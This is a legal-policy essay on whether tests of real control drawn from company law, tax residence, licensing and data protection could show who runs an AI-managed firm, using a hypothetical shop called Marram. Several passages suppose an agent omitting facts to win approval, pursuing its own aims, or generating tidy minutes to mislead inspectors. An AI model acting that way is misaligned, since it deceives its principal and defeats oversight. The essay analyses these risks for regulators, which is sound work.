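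Past events can sometimes show the same thing. If the agent once misread a currency and proposed paying £90,000 for £9,000 worth of candles, the records will show whether anybody stopped it. Similarly, if an investment manager followed an adviser's mistaken recommendation and changed its vote within minutes of the adviser's correction, it was probably not deciding for itself. One mistake proves little, since careful people also miss things, but a year's worth would be informative.

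### Marram under these tests

Marram's shareholder holds all the shares and can appoint the board, so she meets the first three British conditions in every version. Her votes also satisfy the American rule. The tests give different results for who or what else has control. The table applies each test as if a legislature had extended it to software.

| Test | Version A: she sets the strategy | Version B: she approves within seconds | Version C: she signs for a fee |
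|---|---|---|---|
| Shares, votes or board appointments | Nobody else | Nobody else | Nobody else |
| British "significant influence or control" | The agent | The agent | The agent, and the man who installed it if he directs it |
| American power over important matters | The agent | Possibly the agent | The man, and possibly the agent |
| Shadow director | Nobody | The agent under *Deverell*, less clearly under *Buzzle* | The agent, or the man if it passes on his wishes |

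The shadow director test comes closest to the distinction most people would draw. In version A the shareholder instructs the agent, so the test does not apply. In version C she follows the agent's instructions and has no reason of her own to do so, which meets even the stricter Australian requirement.

Under existing law, only the man could be a shadow director in version C. The case against him would be strong if he had told the agent what to send her. *Deverell* does not require proof that he intended each message as an order, and a person can give instructions through a program as well as through a secretary. If he had only installed the agent and let it choose its own aims, it would be harder to call the instructions his. There might then be no shadow director in law, even though the woman would be following orders just as closely.

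The test also has a gap in the most automated cases, because it becomes harder to meet as the shareholder's involvement falls to zero. Suppose the shareholder in version A stops reading the reports and the agent goes on trading through its own access to the bank. The agent gives her no instructions, and she does nothing that could be in accordance with them.

A second category in English law, the de facto director, would fit better. It covers someone who does a director's work without a valid appointment. According to the authorities that Morgan reviews, courts ignore job titles and look at what the person did, including whether he was part of the company's governing system. An agent that sets Marram's budget, hires its managers and decides its dividends is doing a board's work, but one that only reorders candles is not, however many orders it places. A statute that extended both categories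 to software would cover an agent that instructs the director and an agent that does her work in her place.

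## The tax residence test and directors who only sign

For more than a century, tax courts have asked whether a company's directors really run it, because the answer can decide which country taxes the profits. If a company is resident where it is managed, a group can try to choose its residence by appointing directors in Jersey or Amsterdam and sending them documents to sign. The tax authority then argues that someone in the group's home country made the decisions. A shadow director must be someone the board habitually follows, but a residence case may depend on one or two signatures, so judges have had to say what makes a single approval a decision.

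The rule comes from *De Beers Consolidated Mines v Howe*, a 1906 House of Lords case that the Court of Appeal's *HMRC v Development Securities plc & others* (2020) summarises. De Beers mined diamonds in South Africa and had its head office there, but most of its directors lived in England. At their London meetings, they settled the diamond contracts, the use of the profits and the appointment of directors. Lord Loreburn held that a company resides where it carries on its real business, which is where its "central management and control actually abides". That is a question of fact, whatever the company's own rules provide.

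In *Unit Construction v Bullock* (1960), the House of Lords applied the rule to three Kenyan subsidiaries whose boards had stood aside while the parent company's directors ran the companies from London. Viscount Simonds said that acts of management count even if they are irregular, unauthorised or unlawful. A law on AI-held wealth could apply the same principle to AI agents that directors had no power to put in charge.

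### Influence and dictation

Ron and Gail Wood owned nearly all of the Birthdays chain of card shops and wanted to sell it. The Court of Appeal's *Wood & Anor v Inspector of Taxes* (2006), usually called *Wood v Holden*, describes how their advisers at Price Waterhouse arranged to sell about half the shares through offshore companies. In July 1996 one of these companies bought Eulalia, a dormant Dutch company, and a trust company belonging to the bank ABN AMRO became its only managing director. Five days later Eulalia agreed to buy the shares for £23.7 million. It resold them in October for £30.8 million. The Woods would owe about £12.3 million in tax if Eulalia was resident in Britain.

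The tax commissioners who first heard the case found no evidence that ABN AMRO had considered the basis for the £23.7 million price. In their view, signing documents was not management unless the signatory had made an "effective decision" with some minimum of information. The High Court overturned their ruling, and the Court of Appeal agreed. ABN AMRO's representatives had signed, so they must have decided to sign, and there was no evidence that anyone had dictated the decision. Lord Justice Chadwick distinguished outsiders who propose, advise and influence from those who dictate to the board or bypass it. He added that an ill-informed management decision is still a management decision. Sir Christopher Staughton noted that ABN AMRO had the right and the power to refuse.

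This standard is generous, but it was easier to apply to ABN AMRO than it would be to Marram. Chadwick thought it inherently improbable that a major bank would let a client's advisers dictate its actions, and ABN AMRO had a legal department that normally reviewed such documents. A woman who takes a fixed fee to sign whatever arrives has no comparable reputation or staff. The High Court judge had also accepted that the result could be different if directors signed "mindlessly, without even thinking what the documents are".

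### How much a director has to know

Laerstate was a Dutch company that held a large stake in Lonrho, a conglomerate with mines and hotels. Its owner, Dieter Bock, was also Lonrho's joint chief executive in London. He and Johannes Trapman were Laerstate's two directors until Bock resigned on 30 August 1996. On 29 October Trapman, by then the sole director, signed a notice that required the mining company Anglo American to buy the shares for £258 million.

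To decide whether a director like Trapman had made a decision, the First-tier Tribunal's *Laerstate BV v Revenue & Customs* (2009) described four situations:

1. The directors sign an agreement that someone has opened at the signature page, whatever it contains. They have decided nothing.
2. They know what the document is, but lack the absolute minimum of information that anyone would need to decide, such as any knowledge of whether the price is sensible. They have still decided nothing.
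3. They have that minimum, though less than a reasonable director would want, and consider whether to follow the shareholder's wishes. They have made a decision, if a poor one.
4. They have enough information to decide properly, and do so.

The requirement of a minimum amount of information is hard to reconcile with *Wood v Holden*, where the Court of Appeal rejected a very similar one. The tribunal suggested that the appeal judges were thinking of directors who knew too little to decide well, not directors who knew too little to decide at all. The distinction is sensible, but a First-tier Tribunal's reading does not bind other courts.

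The tribunal found that while Bock was a director, he managed Laerstate largely from Britain and mostly outside board meetings. Both men maintained that Bock left the sale to Trapman after resigning, but the tribunal did not believe them. In September Bock had written to Anglo's chief executive about a telephone call in which he had warned that he would be selling "my shares" under the agreement. Trapman had signed the preliminary notice just before Bock wrote. Trapman could have completed the process on 9 October, but he waited another 20 days to claim £258 million, while Bock was still negotiating with Anglo, and never explained why. The tribunal concluded that Trapman signed, and delayed signing, as Bock wished.

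The tribunal also looked at how the company's solicitors had treated the two men. Before Bock resigned, they faxed Trapman a notice and asked him to sign and return it by five o'clock, but gave him no advice on it. They sent Bock a bill with some explanation, but sent Trapman only the bill. Trapman had once spotted small differences between two drafts of a letter, but the tribunal regarded this as administrative work.

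An inspector at Marram could look for delays like Trapman's. If the director never acts until the agent prompts her, even when waiting is expensive, she is probably not deciding when to act.

### Paper directors in Switzerland

The High Court of Australia's *Bywater Investments Limited v Commissioner of Taxation* (2016) concerned four companies that had profited from trading Australian shares. Three claimed to be resident in Switzerland and one in Samoa. Peter Borgas, a director of the three "Swiss" companies, testified that he made the commercial decisions for one of them, Chemical Trustee, in Neuchâtel. The trial judge rejected his evidence as untruthful, and found that documents had been contrived to support it and that nothing happened in Neuchâtel "but the generation of pieces of paper". Vanda Gould, who lived in Sydney, really owned and controlled the companies.

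The High Court upheld the decision. In passages that the Court of Appeal later quoted in *Development Securities*, the court asked whether a local board actually considers a recommendation and adopts it in good faith for the company's benefit, or just carries out directions mechanically. The judges said that if *Wood v Holden* meant a board could carry out directions mechanically and still be in control, courts should not follow it. If an outsider can take over a board that never meets, they saw no logical reason why an outsider could not also take over a board that meets only to pretend that the outsider's decisions are its own.

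Borgas's false evidence made that case easier to decide. Honest directors who read the papers, take legal advice and then do what the parent company wants are much harder to classify.

### Three decisions about one scheme

In 2004 some of the assets of Development Securities, a British property group, were worth less than they had cost. The accounting firm PwC devised a way to increase the tax losses. Three new companies in Jersey would buy the assets with the parent company's money, at their original cost plus an allowance for inflation, and would then move to Britain. PwC estimated the assets' market value at about £35 million and the price at about £62 million. The group hoped to save around £8 million in tax, but the plan would work only if the companies were resident in Jersey when they bought the assets.

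Three of the companies' four directors lived in Jersey. They held four board meetings between 11 June and 12 July, and the first ran from about 11 a.m. to 4 p.m., including lunch. They asked about stamp duty, obtained legal opinions and caught a discrepancy in the notice period. But they did not discuss whether buying the assets was a good idea for the companies or the group. At the meeting that approved the option agreements, an administrator noted by hand that the companies would sign on receiving an "instruction" from the parent. The typed minutes referred to the parent's approval instead. The Jersey directors resigned eight days after deciding to buy the assets.

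The tribunal that heard the witnesses ruled that the companies were resident in Britain. It accepted that the directors knew what they were signing and cared whether it was lawful. But it found that they had considered only whether the companies could lawfully enter into the deal, not whether they should. The parent had told them that the deal was beneficial, and the tribunal treated this assurance as part of the instruction.

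In *Development Securities v HMRC*, the Upper Tribunal reversed the ruling. It reasoned that directors of a wholly owned company should think mainly of the shareholder's interests, and that this shareholder wanted the deal and was paying for it. The long meeting and the questions about stamp duty also suggested that the directors had applied their minds. The tribunal thought they would have needed a significant reason to refuse, such as a material risk that the scheme was unlawful.

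The Court of Appeal restored the original tribunal's ruling in 2020, but its three judges did not fully agree on why. Lord Justice Newey held that the Upper Tribunal had misunderstood that ruling and had given too little weight to the finding that the directors acted on an instruction. Lord Justice David Richards went further, saying that once the directors were acting on an instruction, the decision was inevitably the parent's. Lord Justice Nugee agreed with the outcome because of how the parties had argued the appeal, but had "very considerable reservations" about the original tribunal's reasoning. He thought the instruction explained why the directors had decided to buy the assets, but did not show that they had made no decision. Newey declined to comment on those reservations, so the case is weaker authority for requiring directors to consider the merits than its unanimous result suggests.

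Nugee's approach is simpler, and courts don't have to judge how well directors think, but it would suit a law on AI-held wealth less well. In version C of Marram, the shareholder might read every contract and then sign because she is paid to. Under his approach she could count as the decision-maker, although she has no interest in whether the contract is good.

### Considering, understanding and refusing

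These cases suggest three questions about any important decision: did the director consider whether to make it, did she understand it, and could she have refused? No court has reduced the cases to a single formula.

All three questions are necessary. The Jersey directors understood the scheme, but they never considered its merits. Trapman knew what he was signing, but the tribunal found that he lacked the information to decide whether to sign it. Every director has a formal right to refuse, so that right proves little by itself. It matters more whether she would turn down a lawful but foolish proposal. In *Esquire Nominees* (1971), an Australian judge gave weight to his belief that the directors would have rejected anything they considered improper or inadvisable. The First-tier Tribunal in *Laerstate* treated willingness to refuse only as an example of properly informed decision-making.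 At Marram it deserves more attention, because a director who loses her fee if she refuses may understand a bad contract and still sign it.

American tax law has a broader rule for transfer pricing, the prices that related businesses charge each other. If those prices move profits artificially, the tax authority can reallocate the income. Treasury Regulation 1.482-1 covers any kind of control, direct or indirect, legally enforceable or not, and makes "the reality of the control" decisive. It also presumes control if someone has arbitrarily shifted income or deductions. A legislature could adapt that presumption for version C, where Marram earns the profits and the agent sends them elsewhere. But the regulation does not explain how to recognise real control, so an inspector would still need something like the three questions.

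### Minutes and messages at Marram

If Marram Trading Ltd is registered in Britain, it is resident there for British tax no matter who runs it. An inspector could still use the reasoning in the residence cases to interpret its records.

Suppose the agent proposes a £160,000 contract for candles. In all three versions, the company's minutes record that the director approved it "after careful consideration". That wording proves almost nothing. In *Development Securities*, a Jersey director pointed to similar wording, and the tribunal gave it no real weight. The inspector would learn more from the messages.

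In version A, there may be no messages about this contract, because the agent places orders without asking. The minutes would then be misleading, but the shareholder could still control the company. The First-tier Tribunal looked for whoever made Laerstate's high-level decisions, and it considered the whole course of business instead of isolated acts. At Marram, the inspector might find that in January the shareholder told the agent to stop selling cheap candles and to buy no more than a fifth of its stock from any one supplier, and that in March she rejected its plan for a second shop after asking what the lease would cost. She would then have considered and understood the high-level decisions and refused when she disagreed, while the agent chose the candles within her policy.

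In version B, the log shows that the proposal arrived at 10.14 and that she approved it four seconds later. The proposal included a one-line summary with the price and two competing quotes. She could have refused, and the quotes may have given her the minimum information that *Laerstate* requires. Under *Wood v Holden* she probably made the decision. The Australian judges in *Bywater* would want more evidence that she had considered whether the contract was good for Marram. Her other messages might provide it, for example if they show that she spent an hour the previous week discussing how many candles the shop needed.

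In version C, the agent sends her the signature page and asks for it back by five o'clock. She asks only whether she could be personally liable, and signs when the agent tells her she could not. Like the Jersey directors, she has checked that it is safe to obey, but she has not considered whether Marram needs the candles. If the messages also show that her fee depends on signing, she has little practical power to refuse.

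A director might try to improve her record by asking the agent to explain its proposal. Suppose the shareholder in version B asks why it chose this supplier. It answers that the price is 8 per cent below the next quote and that candles sold well last winter. She reads this and approves the contract. The exchange is good evidence that she considered the contract, but much weaker evidence that she understood it. If the agent has confused the price per candle with the price per box, its explanation will probably contain the same mistake. If it is trying to get the contract approved, it can leave out the supplier's record of late deliveries. In Anthropic's experiment, analysts usually chose the option that researchers had assigned the agent to favour.

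The tax cases allow directors to rely on advice from someone involved in the plan. In *Wood v Holden*, Eulalia hired Price Waterhouse to advise it on reselling the shares, although Price Waterhouse had designed the whole scheme. The High Court judge counted that advice in ABN AMRO's favour. In *Development Securities*, the parent's assurance that the deal was beneficial did not help the Jersey companies' directors. One difference was that this assurance came from the party giving the instruction, whereas Eulalia had hired its adviser itself.

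The same difference separates version B from version C. In version B the shareholder uses the agent for her own business, so its explanation resembles advice from an adviser she has hired, whereas in version C the agent sends her instructions and its explanation is closer to the parent's assurance. Even in version B, though, she should sometimes check the agent's claims against a source it does not control, for example by telephoning the supplier or looking at last winter's sales in the till records. A message in which she halves the order because of what she found would be much stronger evidence that she makes the decisions than repeated requests for an explanation.

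### Human rivals, witnesses and hindsight

In each of these disputes, the tax authority argued that another person or company had made the decisions elsewhere. Marram might have no such person or company behind it. If the agent chose its own aims and runs on servers in three countries, looking for the place of management will not reveal who controls the company. Viscount Simonds came close to this problem in *Unit Construction* when he observed that ignoring the irregular control from London would leave him with "a company without any central management at all". He avoided that result because he could point to directors in London.

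A residence case can also end without the court naming the real decision-maker. In *Wood v Holden*, the commissioners did not accept that Eulalia was managed abroad, but they never identified who had managed it in Britain. The courts that reversed them noted that the tax authority had produced no positive evidence of British control. If officials applied the test to AI this way, they might conclude that the director was in charge only because they had found no other human. A statute would have to allow them to conclude that the AI agent was in charge.

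Human witnesses were also important. At the ten-day first hearing in *Development Securities*, the directors' inability to recall any discussion of the deal's merits counted against them. Bock had to explain in evidence how resigning had put the sale out of his control. An inspector could question Marram's shareholder in the same way, but the agent's account of its past reasons would be newly generated text, possibly from a newer model that had never handled the contract. The inspector could instead rerun the original model on the same proposal with different replies from the director. If the agent went ahead even when she refused, that would be evidence that her approval had made no difference. This would work only if someone had kept the model, its instructions and its access to the same information.

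Written records may become less reliable too. The administrator's handwritten notes in Jersey were valuable partly because she was not writing them to persuade a court. An agent could produce the proposal, the director's questions, its own answers and the minutes in a few seconds, all consistent with one another. In *Wood v Holden*, the Woods first had to prove that Eulalia was not resident in Britain, but once they had produced enough evidence, the tax authority had to answer it. If tidy minutes were enough to shift the burden at Marram, the agent could shift it for her whenever she needed. Logs held by the bank or the model's provider would be better evidence, because neither the director nor the agent could rewrite them.

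Finally, tax courts decide who was in control long after the event. The Woods' sale was in 1996, and the Court of Appeal ruled in 2006. The decision in Laerstate came thirteen years after the sale, and the decision in Development Securities came sixteen years after the scheme. A tax authority can still collect arrears with interest after that long, but anyone enforcing a ban or keeping a register needs an answer while the agent still has the money. At 10,000 decisions a month, Marram's agent would make almost two million more in sixteen years.

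## Tests for people who front for someone else's business

Some laws reserve licences, contracts or discounts for one class of owner, such as small businesses or doctors, which gives anyone outside the class a reason to borrow the name of someone inside it. Tax courts can take sixteen years to decide who ran a company, but an official awarding a licence or contract needs an answer before the winner starts work. Three American tests are meant to catch owners who front for outsiders. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) looks at who does what in the business, the Department of Transportation looks at whether the owner understands the business, and an Oregon law lists powers that an outsider may not hold.

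### Six questions about a radio licence

The FCC licenses the use of radio frequencies, and a licence holder needs its approval before handing control to anyone else. In a 1963 decision called *Intermountain Microwave*, the FCC set out six questions for finding out who really controls a licensed business. The D.C. Circuit's *Telephone and Data Systems, Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (1994) lists them:

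1. Who runs the daily operations?
2. Who makes and carries out policy, including applications to the FCC?
3. Who hires, supervises and dismisses staff?
4. Who is in charge of paying the financing obligations?
5. Who receives the money and profits?
6. Does the licence holder have unrestricted use of the facilities and equipment?

The questions have no fixed weights. In another decision, the FCC wrote that no precise formula exists and that an outsider's influence counts as control only if the outsider can "determine" the licence holder's policies or "dominate" its affairs.

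The FCC used this approach in a dispute over $3.3 billion in discounts. In its 2014 auction of frequencies, very small businesses could claim 25 per cent off. Two companies, SNR and Northstar, claimed the discount on winning bids of $13.3 billion. They were formed 14 and 8 days before the application deadline and had no officers, directors or revenue. Their money came largely from DISH, a telecommunications company with annual revenues of $13 billion, which held an indirect 85 per cent stake in each and managed their operations.

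The FCC decided that DISH controlled both companies and refused the discount. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears many challenges to regulators, upheld that finding in *SNR Wireless LicenseCo, LLC v. Federal Communications Commission* (Pillard, 2017). DISH had contractual rights to manage almost every essential part of the businesses, which were under enormous financial pressure to sell themselves to DISH after five years. They had also bid as if they were arms of DISH instead of separate firms with their own interests. According to a statement quoted in RCR Wireless' *Northstar disputes FCC decision to revoke bidding credits*, there were about two dozen contracts between DISH and the two companies.

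SNR and Northstar had disclosed their relationships with DISH to the FCC, but the result still surprised them. In their petition to the Supreme Court, SNR and Northstar (2018) complained that the FCC's guidance was "vague and scattered" and that the agency had disavowed two staff decisions they had relied on. Pillard accepted that legal control either exists or doesn't, while actual control is a matter of degree. She held that the companies had fair warning of the test, but not that they would be denied a chance to fix the problem. They revised their contracts, but the FCC still found that DISH had control, partly because it could veto leases of the licences, according to Next TV's *FCC*. The D.C. Circuit (2022) was still ruling on the dispute more than seven years after the auction.

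The FCC has also applied the test unevenly. The 1994 case concerned its ruling against La Star, a joint venture that wanted a cellular licence. The FCC had given great weight to a minority investor's part in preparing La Star's application, but in an earlier case it had not counted a similar fact against a licence holder who only reviewed, signed and forwarded papers that others had prepared. The court called this "piecemeal picking and choosing" and sent the La Star case back to the FCC. The licence holder in the earlier case did about as much as Marram's shareholder does in version B.

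The questions also burdened honest businesses. Two FCC members called the standard "anachronistic" in *Joint Statement of Chairman Michael K. Powell and Commissioner Kevin J. Martin*. Under it, a licence holder needed approval before giving up any of a long list of responsibilities, including those for equipment, salaries and staff. The FCC's *Promoting Efficient Use of Spectrum Through Elimination of Barriers* (2003) replaced the standard for companies that lease out their frequencies. A law that treated every task handed to an AI agent as a possible transfer of control would create the same burden once firms automated their payrolls.

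### Owners who must understand the business

The Department of Transportation has run a programme for disadvantaged business enterprises since 1980 to help their owners compete for contracts it partly funds. A firm qualifies only if disadvantaged owners really control it. eCFR's *49 CFR Part 26* (2025) contains the control rules, which the department rewrote in 2024.

The owner must be the ultimate decision-maker in fact, whatever she has delegated. She must hold the highest office in the company and understand its essential operations well enough to make sound managerial decisions; administrative skill alone is not enough. The firm must also show that she "critically analyzes" what others tell her and uses that analysis to make independent decisions. The older wording required only that she have the *ability* to evaluate information critically. The change would matter at Marram, where the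 shareholder may be able to compare two quotes for candles but never do so.

She may delegate operations if she can dismiss the delegate on her own authority and if everyone who deals with the firm can see the chain of command. Others need her consent to make unusual purchases, sign substantial contracts or take decisions that affect the firm's survival. Written policies can cover recurring matters. Nobody else may have as much power as she does, and officials judge this by the size and significance of the decisions, not their number. Marram's 9,990 small orders would therefore not outweigh ten large contracts.

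Officials have to interview the owner and key staff, keep an audio recording, and visit a job site if the firm has one. They also examine work histories, payrolls, bank signature cards and three years of tax returns.

The regulation gives an example of a sham, though it concerns the owner's investment rather than her decisions. A woman says she has put equipment and a large sum of her own cash into a firm. She can show that she transferred the equipment and wrote the cheque from an account she alone owns. She does not mention that her brother-in-law lent her the money and expects it back. The firm is ineligible because the substance of a transaction counts for more than its form. But every document is genuine, and an official would find the loan only by tracing the source of her cash or if she or her brother-in-law disclosed it.

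An interview is harder to fake than a file of documents, but the rules let officials conduct the visit by video. A coach could sit out of view, or an AI agent could put answers on the owner's screen. An official would learn more about what Marram's shareholder understands by meeting her in person, without her phone.

### Powers that a management company may not hold

Oregon has long required doctors to own most of any medical practice. Investors got around this by finding a doctor to hold the shares while a management company ran the business. The Oregon Legislative Assembly responded in June 2025 with Senate Bill 951, and amended it within weeks through *House Bill 3410* (2025).

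The amended law bars a management company from owning most of a practice that it manages, voting other people's shares in it, issuing its shares or paying its dividends. It also bars the company from exercising de facto control over the practice's operations in a way that affects clinical decisions or the quality of care. Such control includes having the final say over:

- hiring, dismissing, scheduling or paying clinicians
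- staffing levels and the time a clinician may spend with a patient
- diagnostic coding
- clinical standards
- billing and collection policies
- advertising the practice under another kind of business's name
- prices
- contracts with insurers and other outsiders

A management company may still advise on and support every part of the business, including budgets and personnel. It may even help carry out the listed activities, as long as it does not take control of them.

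The first major case under the law began when PeaceHealth, a hospital group, decided to replace the local doctors who had staffed its emergency departments for 35 years. It chose ApolloMD, a management company from Georgia. ApolloMD set up a practice called Lane Emergency Physicians, with Dr. Johne Chapman as its owner. The practice was registered in Oregon but listed Atlanta, where ApolloMD is based, as its main place of business. In OPB's *PeaceHealth emergency room deal will test new Oregon law* (2026), ApolloMD's chief executive, Yogin Patel, maintains that all clinical judgement would stay with the practice's physician owner and its clinicians.

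Judge Mustafa Kasubhai heard nearly 30 hours of evidence and argument over four days. Chapman and Patel often testified that they did not know the details of the ownership or set-up, and sometimes deferred to lawyers who were not in the room. *PeaceHealth ER case shows that Oregon’s new medical law has teeth* (Lookout Eugene-Springfield, 2026) reports that the judge called the arrangement a "shell game" and said he believed both men had lied under oath, though he did not refer either for perjury. *Federal judge in Eugene says ApolloMD officials were dishonest under oath* (Eckert, 2026) reports that a hospital executive had remembered ApolloMD's bid because the company had a "playbook". The judge reasoned that if the doctors were following ApolloMD's playbook, then ApolloMD was directing them, as a coach would.

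PeaceHealth then agreed to keep the local group and dropped its plan before any ruling (Michigan Public, 2026), so the case is weaker authority than the hearing suggested. Kasubhai insisted that his spoken findings were part of the record, but on the day of the agreement it was unclear whether he would issue a formal opinion. Members of Congress still introduced a federal version of the law in September 2026 (OPB, *Oregon lawmakers introduce federal bill to end ‘corporate America’s chokehold’*, 2026).

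The case also exposed a weakness in the law's definition of a management company as one that provides services "under a written agreement". ApolloMD and the practice had no written contracts. Kasubhai said the lack of contracts had helped ApolloMD hide its control, and that "a handshake and a wink" did not satisfy the law. But another judge might read the definition literally and conclude that it does not cover a company with nothing in writing. With DISH, by contrast, the FCC could prove control from the contracts.

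Other gaps are deliberate. Hospitals, nursing homes and many other providers are exempt from most or all of the restrictions, and the National Law Review mentions criticism of the law's "numerous carveouts". A management company may also agree in advance that the owner's shares will change hands if the practice breaches the management contract, which may reassure investors, according to the National Law Review. A doctor who can lose her practice this way has less freedom than the list of forbidden powers suggests. The law also gives the right to sue to practices and clinicians who have lost money, so a doctor who is content to lend her name has no loss to sue over.

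### Marram under the three tests

Marram has no radio licence, but the FCC's questions apply to it with little change. The table assumes that the agent handles staff and payments as well as stock, and that version C includes the man who installed the agent and the sister who gets the money.

| Question | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily operations | Agent | Agent, with her approval | Agent |
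| Policy | Shareholder | Agent proposes, she approves | Agent, or the man |
| Staff | Agent | Agent, with her approval | Agent |
| Payments | Agent | Agent, with her approval | Agent |
| Profits | Shareholder | Shareholder | The man's sister |
| Use of the facilities | Shareholder | Shareholder | The man, who has the password |

In version A, three of the six factors point to the shareholder and three to the agent, which shows why the FCC does not simply count them. An official who asks who dominates the company would choose the shareholder, because the agent works within her policy and for her profit. Version B depends on how much weight an approval carries, and the FCC has decided that question both ways. In version C, none of the six factors point to the woman who signs.

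Version A would fail the transportation rules. The agent may place routine orders under a written policy, but the shareholder would have to approve substantial contracts, and she currently approves few or none. She could fix this by changing one setting. In version B she consents to everything, but approving a £160,000 contract in four seconds is not critical analysis, so Marram would need other evidence that she had thought about it. Version C fails almost every part of the rules. If the man lets Marram use his agent for free, Marram would also have to prove that it could survive without the agent, because the rules require this of any firm that depends on someone else's resources on uncommercial terms.

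Oregon's list gives the least satisfactory results. Rewritten for a shop, it might forbid an agent from having the final say over prices, staff and supplier contracts. In version A the agent decides all three, although the shareholder can overrule it. Whether the agent has the *final* say depends on whether a court looks at who has the power to decide or who actually decides. In versions B and C the agent only sends proposals, which look like permitted advice. On a literal reading, version A is therefore most likely to break the law, and version C could comply.

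The Oregon law also protects clinical care. A management company can run the payroll because payroll seldom affects how a doctor treats a patient. A trading company has no equivalent of clinical care, so a legislature would have to choose which decisions matter, such as borrowing or paying out profits.

### An honest owner who cannot check the work

Of the three, the transportation test suits AI agents best, because it depends on what the owner understands and not just on what she signed. It is also the test that people who have done nothing wrong are most likely to fail.

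Suppose the shareholder in version A starts reviewing large orders. In a dry June, the agent proposes spending £60,000 on umbrellas, citing shipping delays, competitors' stock and a long-range weather model. She reads the reasons twice and cannot tell whether they are right, but she approves the order because the agent's last twenty forecasts were good. She is not a front for anyone, because she keeps the profits, bears the losses and can switch the agent off. Yet she has not critically analysed the proposal, and she could not have done so however hard she tried.

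When every manager was human, incompetence was a reasonable sign of a front. If the owner of a paving company knows nothing about paving, somebody else is probably running it, and that person may have a reason to hide. The inference is much weaker when the owner bought software because it forecasts demand better than she does. A strict test would also become harder to pass with every new model, so she could pass this year and fail next year without changing how she works.

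But a legislature can't simply drop the requirement. If she cannot tell a good proposal from a bad one, her right to refuse protects her very little. An agent that began to favour one supplier for reasons of its own would get her signature as easily as before. Failing the test is therefore evidence about who controls Marram, even though she is not to blame for it. It would be a fair reason to put the company on a register, but not to fine her or make her close it.

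A milder test would require the shareholder to be able to supervise the agent, but not to do its work. The transportation rules leave room for this, since the understanding they require varies with the scale and technical complexity of the business. Their older version stated that owners need not know more than their managers. The owner of a bridge-building firm may be unable to repeat her engineers' calculations, but she can hire a second engineer and check whether the last bridge came in on budget. Marram's shareholder cannot judge the forecast, but she can work out that if half the umbrellas go unsold, £30,000 will be tied up until the autumn. If she knows whether Marram can afford that, and cuts the order if it can't, she is making a real decision about the business.

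Supervision of this kind has limits, partly because a good record is weak evidence that an agent will avoid rare disasters. An agent that makes one ruinous proposal in every hundred has about an 82 per cent chance of making twenty proposals without a ruinous one (0.99²⁰). A second opinion helps less if it comes from another agent built on the same model, which may make the same mistake. An official should therefore give more credit for a cap on losses, which works even when nobody notices that the forecast is wrong.

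### Forbidden powers or weighed factors

A list is better for people who want to obey the law. A management company in Oregon can go through its draft contract and remove anything that gives it the final say over prices or staff. SNR and Northstar, by contrast, had to predict how the FCC would weigh the facts, with billions of dollars at stake. Oregon's list still leaves some uncertainty, because de facto control "includes, but is not limited to" the eight powers on it. The legislature presumably kept the list open so that nobody could avoid the law by using a power it doesn't name.

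A detailed list of forbidden powers saves less time than one might expect once a case reaches court. Kasubhai needed nearly 30 hours to hear a case under a statute with such a list, because the parties disputed who really held the powers, not which powers were forbidden. The list saves time when businesses comply without a hearing. If inspectors instead had to weigh factors for every company, and each inspection took 20 hours, covering 50,000 companies would take a million hours, or roughly 600 inspectors working full-time for a year.

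Lists are also easier to avoid, because they show a front's backers exactly which powers to leave with her on paper. If Marram's agent could not sign contracts above £50,000, it could sign two for £49,000, and if it could not instruct the shareholder, it could advise her. An official who weighs factors can treat the two contracts as one and look at what happens when the shareholder ignores the advice. But that flexibility also makes the FCC's decisions inconsistent, and a company as rich as DISH can afford to litigate for years over where the line falls.

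The transportation rules combine the two methods. They set fixed minimums, such as the owner's power to dismiss a delegate and her consent to substantial contracts, and officials then weigh all the facts together. For AI-held wealth, a short list of powers over money could work the same way. Most owners could comply by setting their agent's permissions, and inspectors could weigh all the facts only for companies whose messages or payments look odd.

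Someone still has to notice suspicious arrangements, and rivals did much of this in both the FCC and the Oregon disputes. Eight parties challenged SNR and Northstar's discounts, and the FCC dismissed six of the petitions because the petitioners had not taken part in the auction. In Oregon, the plaintiffs in Eugene Emergency Physicians' *Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) included the practice that was about to lose its contract. Whoever loses a reserved licence has a motive to investigate the winner. But nobody loses a licence when an agent quietly accumulates money through Marram, and the woman who knows most about the arrangement would lose her fee by reporting it.

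## What counts as a human decision when an AI recommends

The tests for fronts are meant to find a person or company behind the owner, but data protection law has a rule for cases where a computer is behind the person who signs. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces this rule to a French law of 1978, which barred courts from basing a decision that assessed someone's behaviour solely on automated processing. The EU extended the idea to other decisions in 1995. These laws protect the people whom decisions are about, such as loan applicants, so they would not cover Marram's orders for candles. But a legislature could borrow the wording that separates a human decision from an automated one.

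### "Solely" automated

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A company may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with that person, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents.

The EU's data protection authorities wrote in joint guidelines in 2017 that human involvement must be meaningful, not token. They rejected a literal reading of "solely", which would exclude any decision that a clerk had approved with a click.

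WageIndicator's *April 2023* summarises a dispute in which Uber argued that humans had reviewed its decisions to deactivate drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected the argument because the reviews in this case were only symbolic, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). If Marram's agent proposed dismissing an employee and the shareholder approved within four seconds, a court that followed this reasoning would probably treat the dismissal as automated.

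In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority imposed a much larger fine, €824,990,000, on Uber for automatically deactivating drivers over suspected fraud or low ratings. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* dates the incidents to between 2018 and 2022. This case is less helpful because the authority did not have to decide how good a human review must be. It found a "complete absence of human intervention", according to the French regulator CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). Uber has appealed. It says its policies include human reviews, as Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

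### A score that others follow

When one company makes a recommendation and another acts on it, each can claim that the other made the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay their debts, and banks use the scores when they consider loans. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court, the CJEU, ruled that such a score can itself be a decision under Article 22 if the bank "draws strongly" on it, even though the bank has the last word.

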